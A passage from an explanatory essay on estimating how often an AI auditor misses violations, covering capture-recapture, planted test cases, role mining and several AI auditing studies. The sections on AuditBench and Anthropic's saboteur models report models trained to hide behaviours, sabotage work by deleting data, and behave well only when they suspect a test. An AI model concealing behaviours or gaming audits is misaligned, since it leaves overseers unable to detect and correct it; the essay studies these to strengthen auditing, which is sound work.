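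The method would work if somebody could sort the violations by difficulty. The formula gives 380 × 120 ÷ 114 = 400 for the easy violations and 20 × 5 ÷ 1 = 100 for the hard ones. But the estimate of 100 depends on a single violation that both detectors found. If they had found two in common, the estimate would have been 50, and if they had found none in common, there would have been no estimate.

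A's estimated recall can also be too low. This will happen if A is good at spotting improper payments and B at spotting misuse of files, because they will find few of the same violations.

Some estimators allow for some items being harder to find than others. Chao's estimator uses the number of items found exactly once and exactly twice. If many items were found only once, many others probably remain unfound. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) adapted it to help legal reviewers decide when to stop searching. In simulations, a cautious version achieved recall similar to earlier methods with less reading. With three or more detectors, analysts can also use statistical models that estimate each detector's error rates.

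One way to guarantee independence is to use people as detector B and have them thoroughly review a random sample of all the records, flagged and unflagged. But in the running example, a sample of 2,000 records would contain only about ten violations. If the auditor had flagged eight of them, its recall could be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

### Modelling violations and detection together

The auditor in the running example correctly flags 0.4% of all records. That could be 80% of the violations if the base rate is 0.5%, or 40% of them if the base rate is 1%:

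rate of detected violations = base rate × recall
0.4% = 0.5% × 80% = 1% × 40%.

Detection-controlled estimation tries to separate how often violations occur from how often examiners detect them, using information about who might commit a violation and who was looking for it. *Detection Controlled Estimation* (Feinstein, 1990) set out the method. It fits two equations at once, one predicting whether a violation occurs and the other predicting whether an examiner detects it if it does.

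Tax evasion is a good example. In *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and its Detection*, Feinstein (1991) fitted two equations to individual tax returns from US compliance studies of 1982 and 1985. The first related the amount of evasion to factors such as income and tax rates. The second estimated the fraction of evasion that government examiners detected, allowing for differences between examiners. He used the results to estimate the income tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay. His estimates were very close to the government's earlier ones.

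Differences between examiners' findings can reveal missed evasion because examiners cannot affect how much evasion took place before the examination. Suppose two examiners receive similar returns, and one finds evasion in 30% of them and the other in 20%. If neither makes false accusations, the second examiner must be missing at least a third of the returns with evasion. An organisation could test an AI auditor the same way by randomly assigning records to two versions and comparing how many violations each finds.

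This only shows how the examiners compare with each other. The first examiner may have found all the evasion, or only half of it. To estimate the total, the analyst must assume that the best examiners find everything, or that the two equations have a particular mathematical form. The result also depends on the examiners receiving comparable cases, or on the model accounting for any differences. If the best examiners get the most suspicious returns, a simple comparison will exaggerate their skill.

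More thorough checks on some cases can replace some of these assumptions. *Statistical Analysis of Compliance Using the NRP Data*, a presentation by Feinstein (2004) to US tax officials, described the simplest version of his model as one that used a calibration sample. For an AI auditor, the equivalent would be a set of records that specialists had investigated in depth.

### A sudden increase in scrutiny

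Sometimes an outside event makes violations much easier to detect in one group than in another. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, a large accounting firm whose clients included Enron, to estimate how much corporate fraud normally goes undetected.

Andersen collapsed in 2002 after its criminal indictment, so all its clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors had a strong incentive to expose old problems before being blamed for them. Investors and journalists also looked closely at Andersen's former clients.

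Dyck and colleagues compared companies that Andersen had audited in 2001 with companies that used other auditors. They counted frauds that started before November 30, 2001, and were discovered later. The extra scrutiny could not have caused these frauds, because they were already under way when it began.

If both groups of companies were equally likely to have committed fraud, any difference in the rate of exposed fraud must come from detection:

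exposed among other companies ÷ exposed among Andersen's clients = normal detection rate ÷ detection rate under scrutiny.

For example, if fraud came to light at 1% of other companies and 3% of Andersen's former clients, the ratio would be one-third. If the scrutiny had exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, the normal detection rate would also be one-third. If it had exposed only 80% of them, the normal rate would be about 27%. The ratio is therefore an upper limit on the normal detection rate, and one minus the ratio is a lower limit on the share of fraud that normally goes undetected.

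In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck and colleagues concluded that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. They estimated that 10% of large public US companies commit securities fraud each year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%.

The key assumption is that Andersen's clients were no more likely to commit fraud than similar companies. If Andersen was unusually lenient or attracted dishonest clients, the study would attribute some of its clients' extra fraud to better detection and underestimate how much fraud is normally detected. The confidence interval covers sampling error but not this possible bias.

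An organisation can avoid the problem by choosing at random which records get extra scrutiny. Suppose investigators interview the people involved in 10,000 randomly chosen records from the running example, which contain about 50 violations. If they find 90% of those, they will report 45, compared with the 40 that the auditor would normally find. Dividing 40 by 45 gives an estimated recall of 89%. This is again an upper limit, above the true figure of 80%, because the investigators also miss some violations.

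### When nobody can judge the sampled records

Elusion tests and score-weighted sampling both give much less precise estimates of recall if reviewers cannot judge even a small share of the sampled records. Suppose reviewers find two violations among the 2,000 records in the elusion test and cannot judge 20 others. The sample could then contain 2 to 22 violations. Scaling up gives between 99 and 1,089 missed violations, and a recall between 27% and 80%, before allowing for sampling error. If reviewers could not judge 60% of the sample, the same share as for the flags, recall could be below 1%.

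The organisation can still estimate recall if it assumes a violation rate for the 20 unjudged records, but the estimate then depends mostly on that assumption. If these records are ten times as likely as the others to contain a violation, they contain about 0.2 violations on average, and estimated recall is 79%. The organisation would need a good reason to believe the rate was no higher, because it could be far higher if people hide violations by removing the evidence.

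The other methods need correct verdicts on the violations that detectors report, but not on the records that every detector missed, so they can still work when nobody can judge those missed records.

| Method | What people must be able to judge | What happens if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Elusion test or score-weighted sampling | Every sampled record | The range of possible recall widens quickly |
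| Capture-recapture | The flags from both detectors | False flags distort the overlap |
| Detection-controlled estimation | The violations that examiners report | False reports look like successful detection |
| Comparison after extra scrutiny | The violations found with and without it | The ratio may compare accusations, not violations |

In the capture-recapture example, B might also raise 100 false flags that nobody can identify as false. If A raises none of them, A's estimated recall falls from 92% to 115 ÷ 225, or 51%. If A raises all of them, its estimated recall rises to 215 ÷ 225, or 96%.

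Capture-recapture, detection-controlled estimation and comparisons after extra scrutiny therefore work for violations that are hard to find, as long as people can recognise them once they are found. These methods cannot measure recall for violations that nobody could confirm even then, unless the tester knows where the violations are because somebody planted them, or assumes that the auditor finds them as often as it finds others.

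## Testing the auditor on violations whose answer is known

A tester who plants a violation knows it is there, even if no reviewer could tell from the record. Suppose a hospital invents a patient and asks a clerk to open the patient's file without a reason. A reviewer who saw only the log could not rule out that a doctor had phoned and given the clerk a reason. The tester knows there was no call, because the tester arranged the event.

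Rosso and colleagues planted attacks to test human analysts, and the same approach works for an AI auditor. In the running example, a tester picks 100 ordinary records at random and alters 50 of them so that each contains a violation. The tester makes similar but harmless edits to the other 50, such as changing one valid payment date to another, and uses them as clean controls. Without these controls, an auditor that could detect only that a record had been edited would seem to catch every violation. The tester then mixes all 100 records in with the rest, keeps the list secret, and runs the auditor as usual.

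A flag counts as a catch only if it names the planted violation. Otherwise, an auditor that makes many complaints about every record would get credit for violations it missed. The tester should also leave the planted records out of any precision estimate, since they would not appear in ordinary use.

Suppose the auditor catches 45 of the 50 planted violations. Its estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 78% to 97%. Its true recall is 80%, just inside the interval. If the planted violations were like the real ones, the auditor would catch 45 or more only about 5% of the time.

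More likely, the planted violations are easier. In the earlier capture-recapture example, 400 of the 500 real violations were easy and 100 were hard, and the auditor found 95% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. People plant violations they can think of, and those may well be easy ones. If 47 of the 50 planted violations are easy and three are hard, the auditor will catch about 45 on average.

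The confidence interval covers only the chance variation from drawing 50 cases of this type. It doesn't cover the difference between planted and real violations, so planting more cases of the same type can narrow the interval around the wrong value. If the auditor caught 450 of 500, the interval would run from about 87% to 92% and exclude the true recall.

The tester could instead plant 25 easy and 25 hard violations. If the auditor caught 24 of the easy ones and five of the hard ones, and 80% of real violations were easy, its estimated recall would be 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 20%, or 81%. But the tester would have to know the real mix, which is difficult to learn because the auditor misses most of the hard violations. Without knowing the mix, recall could be anywhere from 20% to 96%, even before allowing for sampling error.

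The controls provide little information about precision unless there are a great many of them. If the auditor flags none of the 50, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is still 5.8%. At that rate, it would raise about 5,800 false flags among the 99,500 clean records, compared with the 600 it actually raises. Even 500 controls without a false flag would only lower the limit to 0.6%, which is the auditor's true rate.

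### Planted bugs in the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, a US military research agency, ran one of the largest tests of this kind. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven teams' automated systems searched open-source programs for vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities, or 86%. DARPA had first counted 70 planted vulnerabilities, which would have made the share 77%, so testers can miscount even violations they planted themselves.

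Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the competition in *SoK*, using the organisers' data. Most of the planted vulnerabilities were new ones modelled on old bugs, so that AI models could not have seen them in training. To judge how hard the vulnerabilities were to find, the researchers ran ordinary fuzzing software, which feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs and checks for crashes. It found 30 of the 40 vulnerabilities in C programs but only four of the 23 in Java programs, or 34 of 63 overall.

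The organisers made some of the planted vulnerabilities easy to find because they wanted to test whether the systems could repair them. The teams' systems found 22 of the 29 that fuzzing had missed, or 76%. Recall would therefore have been lower than 86% if the organisers had planted fewer easy ones. The 86% also counts every vulnerability that at least one of the seven systems found, so it is not the recall of any single system.

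Some misses came from how the systems ran rather than from their judgement. Two of the leading systems stopped working partway through the 143-hour final. One planted bug crashed its program only on the second run, so systems that tried each input once discarded valid evidence. A test of the whole process, like this one, counts such failures against recall, and it should, because they would also occur in ordinary use.

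As controls, the organisers sent the systems 13 reports of supposed vulnerabilities, eight of them valid and five invalid. One team's system assessed ten correctly and another's nine, but a system that called every report valid would have got eight right. The winning system wrongly accepted two of the five invalid reports.

The systems also found vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. This is good evidence that the systems can find more than planted bugs, but it doesn't show what fraction of the unplanted ones they found.

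### Inserted and natural bugs

OpenAI directly compared planted and natural errors when it tested CriticGPT, a model that looked for bugs in code written by ChatGPT (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and wrote an explanation of each. They also ran an AI critic on the edited code and were asked to make sure that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. This requirement made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

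For comparison, the researchers collected natural bugs from ChatGPT's answers. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch, which is the reverse of the running example, where the planted violations are too easy to catch. The natural bugs were not a fair sample either, because an earlier human rater had already noticed each of them.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On the natural bugs, raters preferred its critiques to the contractors' 63% of the time, and to ChatGPT's also 63% of the time. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* attributes the preference over ChatGPT partly to fewer trivial complaints and fewer imaginary problems. These preferences don't measure recall, because raters can prefer a critique that misses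 the bug.

The researchers had trained CriticGPT mostly on code with inserted bugs, and its basic version learned not to report many types of error that were rare among those bugs. This version's improvement over ChatGPT was larger on inserted bugs than on natural ones, so a test using only inserted bugs would have overestimated the improvement.

OpenAI later built a code reviewer for everyday use. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) tested it on bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The researchers point out that this test cannot show whether any new findings are correct. It probably also overstates recall, because a new reviewer may easily find what a similar model found before. In ordinary use, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is useful evidence from real work,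 but it doesn't measure precision, since programmers may ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one.

### Models with hidden behaviours

When the auditor examines other AI systems, a tester can plant a violation by training a model to misbehave. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering every user, giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

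The researchers made four versions of each behaviour. They trained half the models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and half on invented documents that described it. Many of the models confessed when asked, so the researchers then trained them not to, using only examples of good concealment for half of each group and also penalising confessions for the rest.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned a target model until it had written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another AI model judged that any of the ten guesses matched that behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each target with each set of tools.

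| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the target's reply for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Changing the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text instead of answering a question. The helper model writes many different prompts for the target and returns all the results. Without the helper, the top three tools were no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent often didn't use them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it.

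Success depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents and on good concealment alone, but 22.2% for models trained on demonstrations and penalised for confessing. The best tool succeeded on about 85% of runs with document-trained models and 58.0% of runs overall, so its rate with the other models must have been only about 31%. Text completion suits models trained on documents because it leads them to produce similar text.

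A tester who had used only documents would therefore have reported a recall of 85% for this auditor, and one who had used only demonstrations would have reported 31%. Each figure comes from 448 runs, so a simple confidence interval would extend only about four percentage points either way. Neither figure reliably indicates how often the auditor would find behaviours that arise by accident in ordinary training. Those may be harder to find, because the narrow training used in these tests can leave obvious traces inside a model.

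*AuditBench* also measures recall but not precision. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the auditor could not wrongly flag a model that had none. The auditor could also succeed when nine of its ten guesses were wrong. If each guess were a flag that somebody had to investigate, precision in such a run would be 10%.

### Three saboteurs and two benign models

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller test at Anthropic that included innocent models. The researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to evade an audit. Two other versions were benign. An automated agent based on Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions.

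One of the researchers, Sam Bowman, had two hours to study the results without knowing which model was which. He identified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the benign models.

The auditor judged all five models correctly, but five is a very small sample. An auditor with recall r catches three saboteurs out of three with probability r³, which is at least 5% whenever r is at least about 37%. An auditor with a false positive rate of f clears two benign models out of two with probability (1 − f)², which is at least 5% whenever f is at most about 78%. The test therefore shows that recall is above about 37% and that the false positive rate is below about 78%, with one-sided 95% confidence for each bound. At the same confidence level, the auditor would have to catch 29 saboteurs out of 29 to show that its recall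 is above 90%, and clear 29 benign models out of 29 to show that its false positive rate is below 10%.

Those limits also depend on future saboteurs resembling these three, which all came from the same original model and sabotaged openly at least some of the time. Treutlein and colleagues expect subtle underperformance that looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to detect.

The automated agent did much worse without Bowman. Its overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had almost always noted the sabotage in its summaries of individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of summaries. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

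Because the testers knew the answer, they could trace where the process went wrong. In *AuditBench*, too, the agent sometimes received good evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One target became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery. Better ways of combining and interpreting transcripts might fix either problem, but collecting more of them would not.

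A tester can also make an auditor look better by choosing unusually well-behaved controls. The two benign models Anthropic used as controls misbehaved more often than its publicly released Claude models. Compared with a released model, all three saboteurs would have stood out on average scores alone, and the automated agent would have seemed much better.

### When experts know the answer and users do not

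Instead of planting violations, a tester can sometimes use cases where experts already know the right answers, and withhold those answers from the people who use the AI. Ajeya Cotra, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), called this approach "sandwiching" because the AI's ability lies between the users' and the experts'. In one of her examples, people without medical training try to get reliable medical advice from an AI model that knows more than they do, and doctors judge the result afterwards.

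Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simple version of this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with help from an AI model that often made mistakes. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult. The researchers checked the answers against existing answer keys instead of asking experts.

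With the model's help, participants scored about ten percentage points higher than the model did alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without it. These results come from only four people on each task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group because the test was meant for people who didn't already know more than the model. On the exam questions, for example, the excluded person scored 84% unaided, compared with 57% for the others.

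Later results were less encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged the answers of a much stronger model. Structured forms of assistance helped them no more overall than simply consulting the model. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found a way to combine human and AI judgments of whether statements were accurate. The AI did better than people where it was confident and worse where it was not, so the best policy was to use its judgment above a certain level of confidence and people's judgment below it. But the researchers could choose the right cut-off only because they knew the answers.

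Sandwiching is useful for an AI auditor because it can imitate unconfirmable flags. In the running example, experts have settled 400 flags. The tester gives other reviewers the same flags and the auditor's arguments, but withholds the files that settled them. Comparing the reviewers' verdicts with the experts' shows how often people go wrong when they have little but the auditor's argument to rely on. The Rogan–Gladen formula could then correct the reviewers' verdicts on the 600 flags that are really unconfirmable, if the reviewers' error rates are the same for both groups of flags. The rates may differ, because the auditor's arguments may be clearer for the flags experts could settle.

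### From checkable problems to harder ones

Sandwiching stops working once the AI knows more than every expert. Cotra argued that methods developed this way might still work. She saw no particular reason for a method to fail just as the AI passes the best expert if it helps people at several levels of ability, in several fields, and never relies on the experts' knowledge. One reader replied that business owners have long had to rely on lawyers whose work they cannot judge, and that nobody has found a good solution.

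The disagreement is partly about whether harder problems differ in kind from easier ones. Some evidence comes from training AI models on easy problems and testing them on hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the problems in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty. Training on one level helped less the further the test level was from it, whether the test problems were harder or easier.

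*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. In its planning tasks, nearly every training method improved results on hard problems even when the training problems were all easy. The two findings are compatible, because a model can improve on hard problems and still do much worse on them than on easy ones. Although both findings concern what a model learns rather than how well a tester can predict its accuracy, they are a reason not to assume that an auditor will have the same recall on hard violations as on easy ones.

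In a more direct test, CriticGPT's developers gave contractors two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one right and one wrong, and asked which was right. An early critic did not significantly help them choose, although AI critiques had helped people write more complete reviews of ordinary code. The result is from 2024 and today's models are far more capable, but it shows that a benefit measured on easier work can disappear on harder work.

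### Judging whether the results carry over

A tester can look for this kind of decline by planting violations at several levels of difficulty. Suppose the tester plants 100 violations in the running example, and the auditor has to check one record or compare two, four or eight to notice each violation.

| Records to compare | Planted | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 100% |
| 2 | 25 | 24 | 96% |
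| 4 | 25 | 21 | 84% |
| 8 | 25 | 15 | 60% |
| All | 100 | 85 | 85% |

The overall figure of 85% depends on how many violations the tester chose to plant at each level. The decline in recall across levels is more informative, because it suggests that recall would be below 60% for a violation spread over 16 records. If recall had stayed constant, the tester would have some reason to expect similar recall on violations slightly harder than the hardest ones planted.

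Using several methods to plant violations is just as important, as *AuditBench* shows. Staff could invent some violations, an outside fraud investigator could invent others, and an AI model could write more. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert errors, because these might resemble the models' natural mistakes more than errors people insert. The tester should report recall separately for each method. If the figures are 95%, 90% and 40%, the average of 75% hides the fact that the auditor misses most violations planted by the third method.

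Another check is to compare the auditor's detection rate on planted violations with its rate on real ones that came to light in some other way, such as through a complaint. If the auditor catches 90% of the planted violations but only 50% of those that people complained about, the planted ones are probably too easy. Even if the two rates agree, both can be wrong. In the capture-recapture example, the auditor found 92% of the violations that a second detector found, close to the 90% for planted violations, but both figures are too high because easy violations are overrepresented in both groups.

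Testers should also check whether accidental clues, such as formatting or timestamps, give away the planted records. If a simple program could pick out the records from these clues, the auditor could too, and its score would be weak evidence of how well it detects violations. McAleese and colleagues, for example, trained AI models to tell whether somebody had tampered with a piece of code, which was difficult for small models.

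Finally, testers should retire cases after using them to improve the auditor. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of the auditor on the same 50 planted violations, and each version has a true recall of 80% on violations of that type. If the versions make their mistakes independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one will catch 45 or more. The developer would choose that version and report a recall of at least 90%, even though the version is no better than the others.

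*AuditBench* has a mild form of this problem. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, and one of the successes they highlight involves one of those 12. They have also released all the models and their training data, which lets other researchers repeat the work, but developers may now train new auditors on the same cases. An organisation that wants a fair final test should set aside some cases that nobody has used.

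### When the tested system recognises the test

An AI system may behave well because it detects that it is being audited. One of Anthropic's saboteur models was ordered to release another AI model without permission. In its reasoning, it considered whether the situation was real or a test, and noted that refusing in a test might give it more freedom for sabotage later. It then refused, which would have looked like good behaviour to anyone who had not read that reasoning.

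Anthropic tried to make Petri's tests harder to recognise. A classifier screened each of the auditor's messages before the target saw it, and triggered a new version if the message seemed unrealistic. Researchers also rewrote the seed instructions to add details such as names and places and to make opportunities to misbehave less obvious. With both changes, the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of a test fell by a median of 47.3%. It fell by 37.2% with the classifier alone and by 21.7% with the rewritten instructions alone.

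About half the problem therefore remained in a typical Claude model. Anthropic also designed the changes around cases in which a model says it is being tested. Anthropic expects the changes to reduce cases in which a model recognizes a test without saying so, too, but has no firm evidence of how much.

As a side effect of the changes, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Researchers who read the transcripts found that some models had overlooked the opportunity, which came later in the conversation and among more routine material. If a model misbehaves less after a test becomes more realistic, it may therefore only have missed the opportunity.

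Testers can tell these explanations apart by recording whether the model noticed each opportunity to misbehave and whether it mentioned being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in ten of 50 scenarios, overlooks the opportunity in 20, and behaves well in another ten after saying it is being tested. It misbehaves in 20% of all the scenarios, but in 50% of the 20 where it saw the opportunity and did not mention a test. Even the 50% could be too low, because the model may have recognised some of those 20 scenarios as tests without saying so.

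An auditor's recall on saboteurs that don't try to hide is also a poor guide to its recall on saboteurs that behave well whenever they suspect an audit. Treutlein and colleagues propose building the second type for future tests. If an auditor caught nine of ten open saboteurs but only three of ten that watched for audits, its developers would know to make the scenarios more realistic first.

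## Testing on held-out data: how role mining is evaluated without the true roles

An organisation may have no cases with known answers, but it usually has plenty of ordinary records. A tester can hide some of them, let the auditor learn from the rest, and check how well it predicts the hidden records. Researchers in role mining, a branch of computer security, rely on this kind of test because they almost never know the right answers.

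Role mining starts with a table of the permissions each user holds, such as permission to open patient files. An algorithm infers the job roles behind the table, each a set of permissions that go together. Companies use the roles to replace thousands of individual permissions with a shorter list. The algorithm can also act as an auditor by reporting permissions that don't fit their holder's roles, such as those left over from an old job. Xiang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications*, count wrongly set permissions among the main causes of data breaches in web applications.

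### Predicting the permissions of held-out users

Frank, Buhmann and Basin (2018), in *Role Mining with Probabilistic Models*, propose a test that doesn't require the true roles. Suppose a hospital has six employees and five permissions:

| | Email | Patient files | Prescriptions | Invoices | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
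| Carla | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| David | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Elena | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Farid | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The tester first splits the employees at random, for example by holding out Elena and Farid. The algorithm then uses the other four to infer a clinical role (email, patient files and prescriptions) and a finance role (email, invoices and payments). It gives David the finance role and flags his access to patient files.

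Next, the tester gives each held-out employee the roles of the training employee with the most similar permissions. Elena differs from Ana and Ben in one permission, from David in two and from Carla in three, so she gets the clinical role. Farid matches Carla exactly and gets the finance role.

Finally, the tester compares the permissions in those roles with the ones Elena and Farid really have. The only mistake among the ten entries is Elena's access to invoices, so the error is 10%.

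Another split could give a different result. If Carla and Farid were held out, David would be the only finance employee left, and the algorithm would probably treat access to patient files as part of his role. It would then wrongly predict that access for both Carla and Farid, giving an error of 20%. To reduce the effect of chance, Frank and colleagues averaged the results of five random splits, each with 80% of the users for training.

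The test works because many users share a role, while a random exception belongs to only one user. An algorithm that mistakes exceptions for roles will make worse predictions about new users. But no algorithm can predict the exceptions, so even a perfect one would make some errors. The result is therefore useful mainly for comparing algorithms on the same data.

### Results on company data

Frank and colleagues compared five algorithms on access data from HP. The table below shows five of the six datasets and adds a trivial rule, which predicts that nobody has any permissions. That rule's error is the share of possible permissions that users hold. *Evaluating Role Mining Algorithms* (Molloy, Li and colleagues, 2009) reports this share for the same data.

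| Data | Users | Permissions | Error of recommended algorithm | Range for all five | Error of trivial rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco firewalls, Americas | 3,477 | 1,587 | 1.0% | 1.0% to 1.1% | 1.9% |
| Checkpoint firewall 1 | 365 | 709 | 4.6% | 4.5% to 13.6% | 12.3% |
| Checkpoint firewall 2 | 325 | 590 | 3.4% | 3.4% to 19.9% | 19.0% |
| Lotus Domino server | 79 | 231 | 1.7% | 1.7% to 2.3% | 4.0% |
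| Cisco firewalls, EMEA | 35 | 3,046 | 8.7% | 7.3% to 10.1% | 6.8% |

The algorithm that Frank and colleagues recommend, which lets each user have several roles, was the best or close to it on most of the data. It also had the lowest error on data from a separate company with 4,900 users. But the trivial rule beat all five algorithms on the EMEA data, which has only 35 users, and beat two of the five on the two Checkpoint firewalls.

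A low error is therefore less impressive than it looks when most users hold few permissions. Similarly, the program that never flags anything in the running example is 99.5% accurate because so few cases should be flagged.

If an auditor flags every entry it fails to predict, its error is the share of entries it flags. In the hospital, the algorithm failed to predict only Elena's access to invoices, so an auditor would flag that entry. In the running example, an auditor that flags 1,000 of 100,000 records this way has an error of 1%, whether all, 400 or none of its flags are correct.

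Comparing two algorithms gives a little more information about precision. On the second Checkpoint firewall, one algorithm had an error of 3.4% and another had 19.9%. If neither can predict real exceptions, most of the second algorithm's extra errors probably come from ordinary permissions that it would wrongly flag.

### Confidence in individual permissions

The recommended algorithm also calculates a probability for each entry in the table, and an auditor could use these probabilities to rank its flags. To test them, Frank and colleagues generated tables from known roles, replaced between 5% and 75% of the entries with random values, and had the algorithms reconstruct the original tables.

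The more confident an algorithm was about an entry, the less often it was wrong. In the worst case, the error rates were 8% for wrongly missing permissions and 7.5% for wrongly granted ones. But the conditions were favourable, because the researchers generated the tables from the same model that one of the algorithms used.

The test also counted two kinds of mistake separately. An auditor based on the algorithm would miss a violation where the algorithm repeats an error from the corrupted table, and would raise a false flag where it changes a correct entry. The recommended algorithm and its closest rival made about the same number of mistakes in total, but the rival repeated more old errors and introduced fewer new ones. An auditor based on the rival would therefore miss more violations but raise fewer false flags, a difference that the total error does not show.

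### An error or an intended exception

David's access to patient files may be a mistake, or he may need it to settle disputes about bills. Frank and colleagues state that an algorithm cannot be expected to distinguish an error from an intended exception without further information. Two hospitals could have identical tables even though David's access is a mistake in one and deliberate in the other. An algorithm given only the table would treat both cases the same, so it would be wrong about one.

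Confidence scores don't solve this problem, because they measure how well a permission fits the roles. A deliberate exception, which is a benign trigger in the terms used earlier, may fit them very badly.

At the large company, knowing an employee's organisational unit removed 88% of the uncertainty about a typical permission, while knowing their job code, which Frank and colleagues had expected to be highly relevant, removed only 50%. Frank and colleagues also warn that an attribute can seem informative just because few people share each value, and cite an earlier study in which users' last names appeared highly relevant.

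Even with the organisational unit, the auditor could only confirm that David's access is unusual for somebody in finance. To learn whether it is wrong, the auditor would need a record of why he has it, such as an approved request, or somebody who knows the reason.

### Fewer roles, a closer fit, or known roles

Many role mining algorithms try to describe the table with as few roles as possible, or to match it as closely as possible. An algorithm can easily match the table perfectly by giving every user a separate role. In the hospital, a special role for David would reduce the training error from one entry in 20 to zero, but it would also remove the only flag.

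The number of roles is not a reliable guide either. Molloy and colleagues compared nine algorithms and reported results for eight of them. HPr produced the fewest roles, an average of 102 across eight datasets, compared with 160 for HierarchicalMiner. But when the researchers also counted every link between users, roles and permissions, HierarchicalMiner produced the simplest results, and HPr ranked seventh.

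Molloy and colleagues also generated data from known roles to measure how closely each algorithm recovered them. In one type of company, employees had business roles made up of smaller functional roles. More than 40 of HierarchicalMiner's highest-ranked roles were nearly identical to original ones, while HPr was among the worst algorithms. In the other type, permissions belonged to the whole company, a department or an office. HPr was among the best there and HierarchicalMiner among the worst, but no algorithm came as close to the original roles as HierarchicalMiner had in the first type.

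The best algorithm on synthetic data therefore depends on how someone chose to build the data. *Effective Evaluation of Relationship-Based Access Control Policy Mining* (Iyer and Masoumzadeh, 2022) suggests properties that such test cases should have and algorithms for repairing cases that lack them. This can make the tests fairer, but a company still has to judge which synthetic data resembles its own.

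### Held-out tests for other kinds of rules

Some organisations grant permissions based on attributes instead of roles. For example, an employee might be allowed to read a task if they work on its project and have the right expertise. Xu and Stoller (2013), in *Mining Attribute-based Access Control Policies*, tested an algorithm that infers such rules. They trained it on 10% to 50% of the users and resources, then tested its rules on held-out users and resources.

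They divided the number of wrong predictions by the number of permissions the held-out users really had, not by the number of possible permissions. Predicting no permissions then gives an error of 100%, so the trivial rule has no advantage. In the hospital example, Elena and Farid have seven permissions between them, so one wrong prediction gives an error of 14% instead of 10%.

For a university policy and a health care policy, the error was zero even with the smallest training set. For a project management policy, it was 11% with 10% of the data and fell to zero with 35%. But the researchers had written these policies, and the data contained no errors or exceptions. The results show that the algorithm can learn a tidy set of rules from a small sample, which is easier than learning from a real company's records.

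In a separate test, Xu and Stoller added errors to the data and checked whether the algorithm reported them. They compared the list of added errors with the list of reported ones, dividing the number of entries on both lists by the number on at least one. For wrongly granted permissions, this ratio always averaged at least 0.94. Precision and recall can't be lower than the ratio, so both also averaged at least 0.94. For wrongly missing permissions, the ratio fell as low as 0.63.

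Two features of the test probably made the task easier. To imitate an experienced administrator, the researchers chose the algorithm settings that best recovered the added errors. They also added the errors at random, whereas someone who changes jobs may keep a whole group of old permissions that looks much like a role.

Cotrini, Corinzia and colleagues (2019), in *The Next 700 Policy Miners*, held out individual pairs of users and permissions instead of whole users. Where they had a full table of permissions, they divided the pairs into five parts, and used each part in turn to test a policy learned from the other four. They reported two rates:

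- the true positive rate, which is the share of permissions in the held-out data that the policy would also grant
- the false positive rate, which is the share of pairs without a permission for which the policy would grant one.

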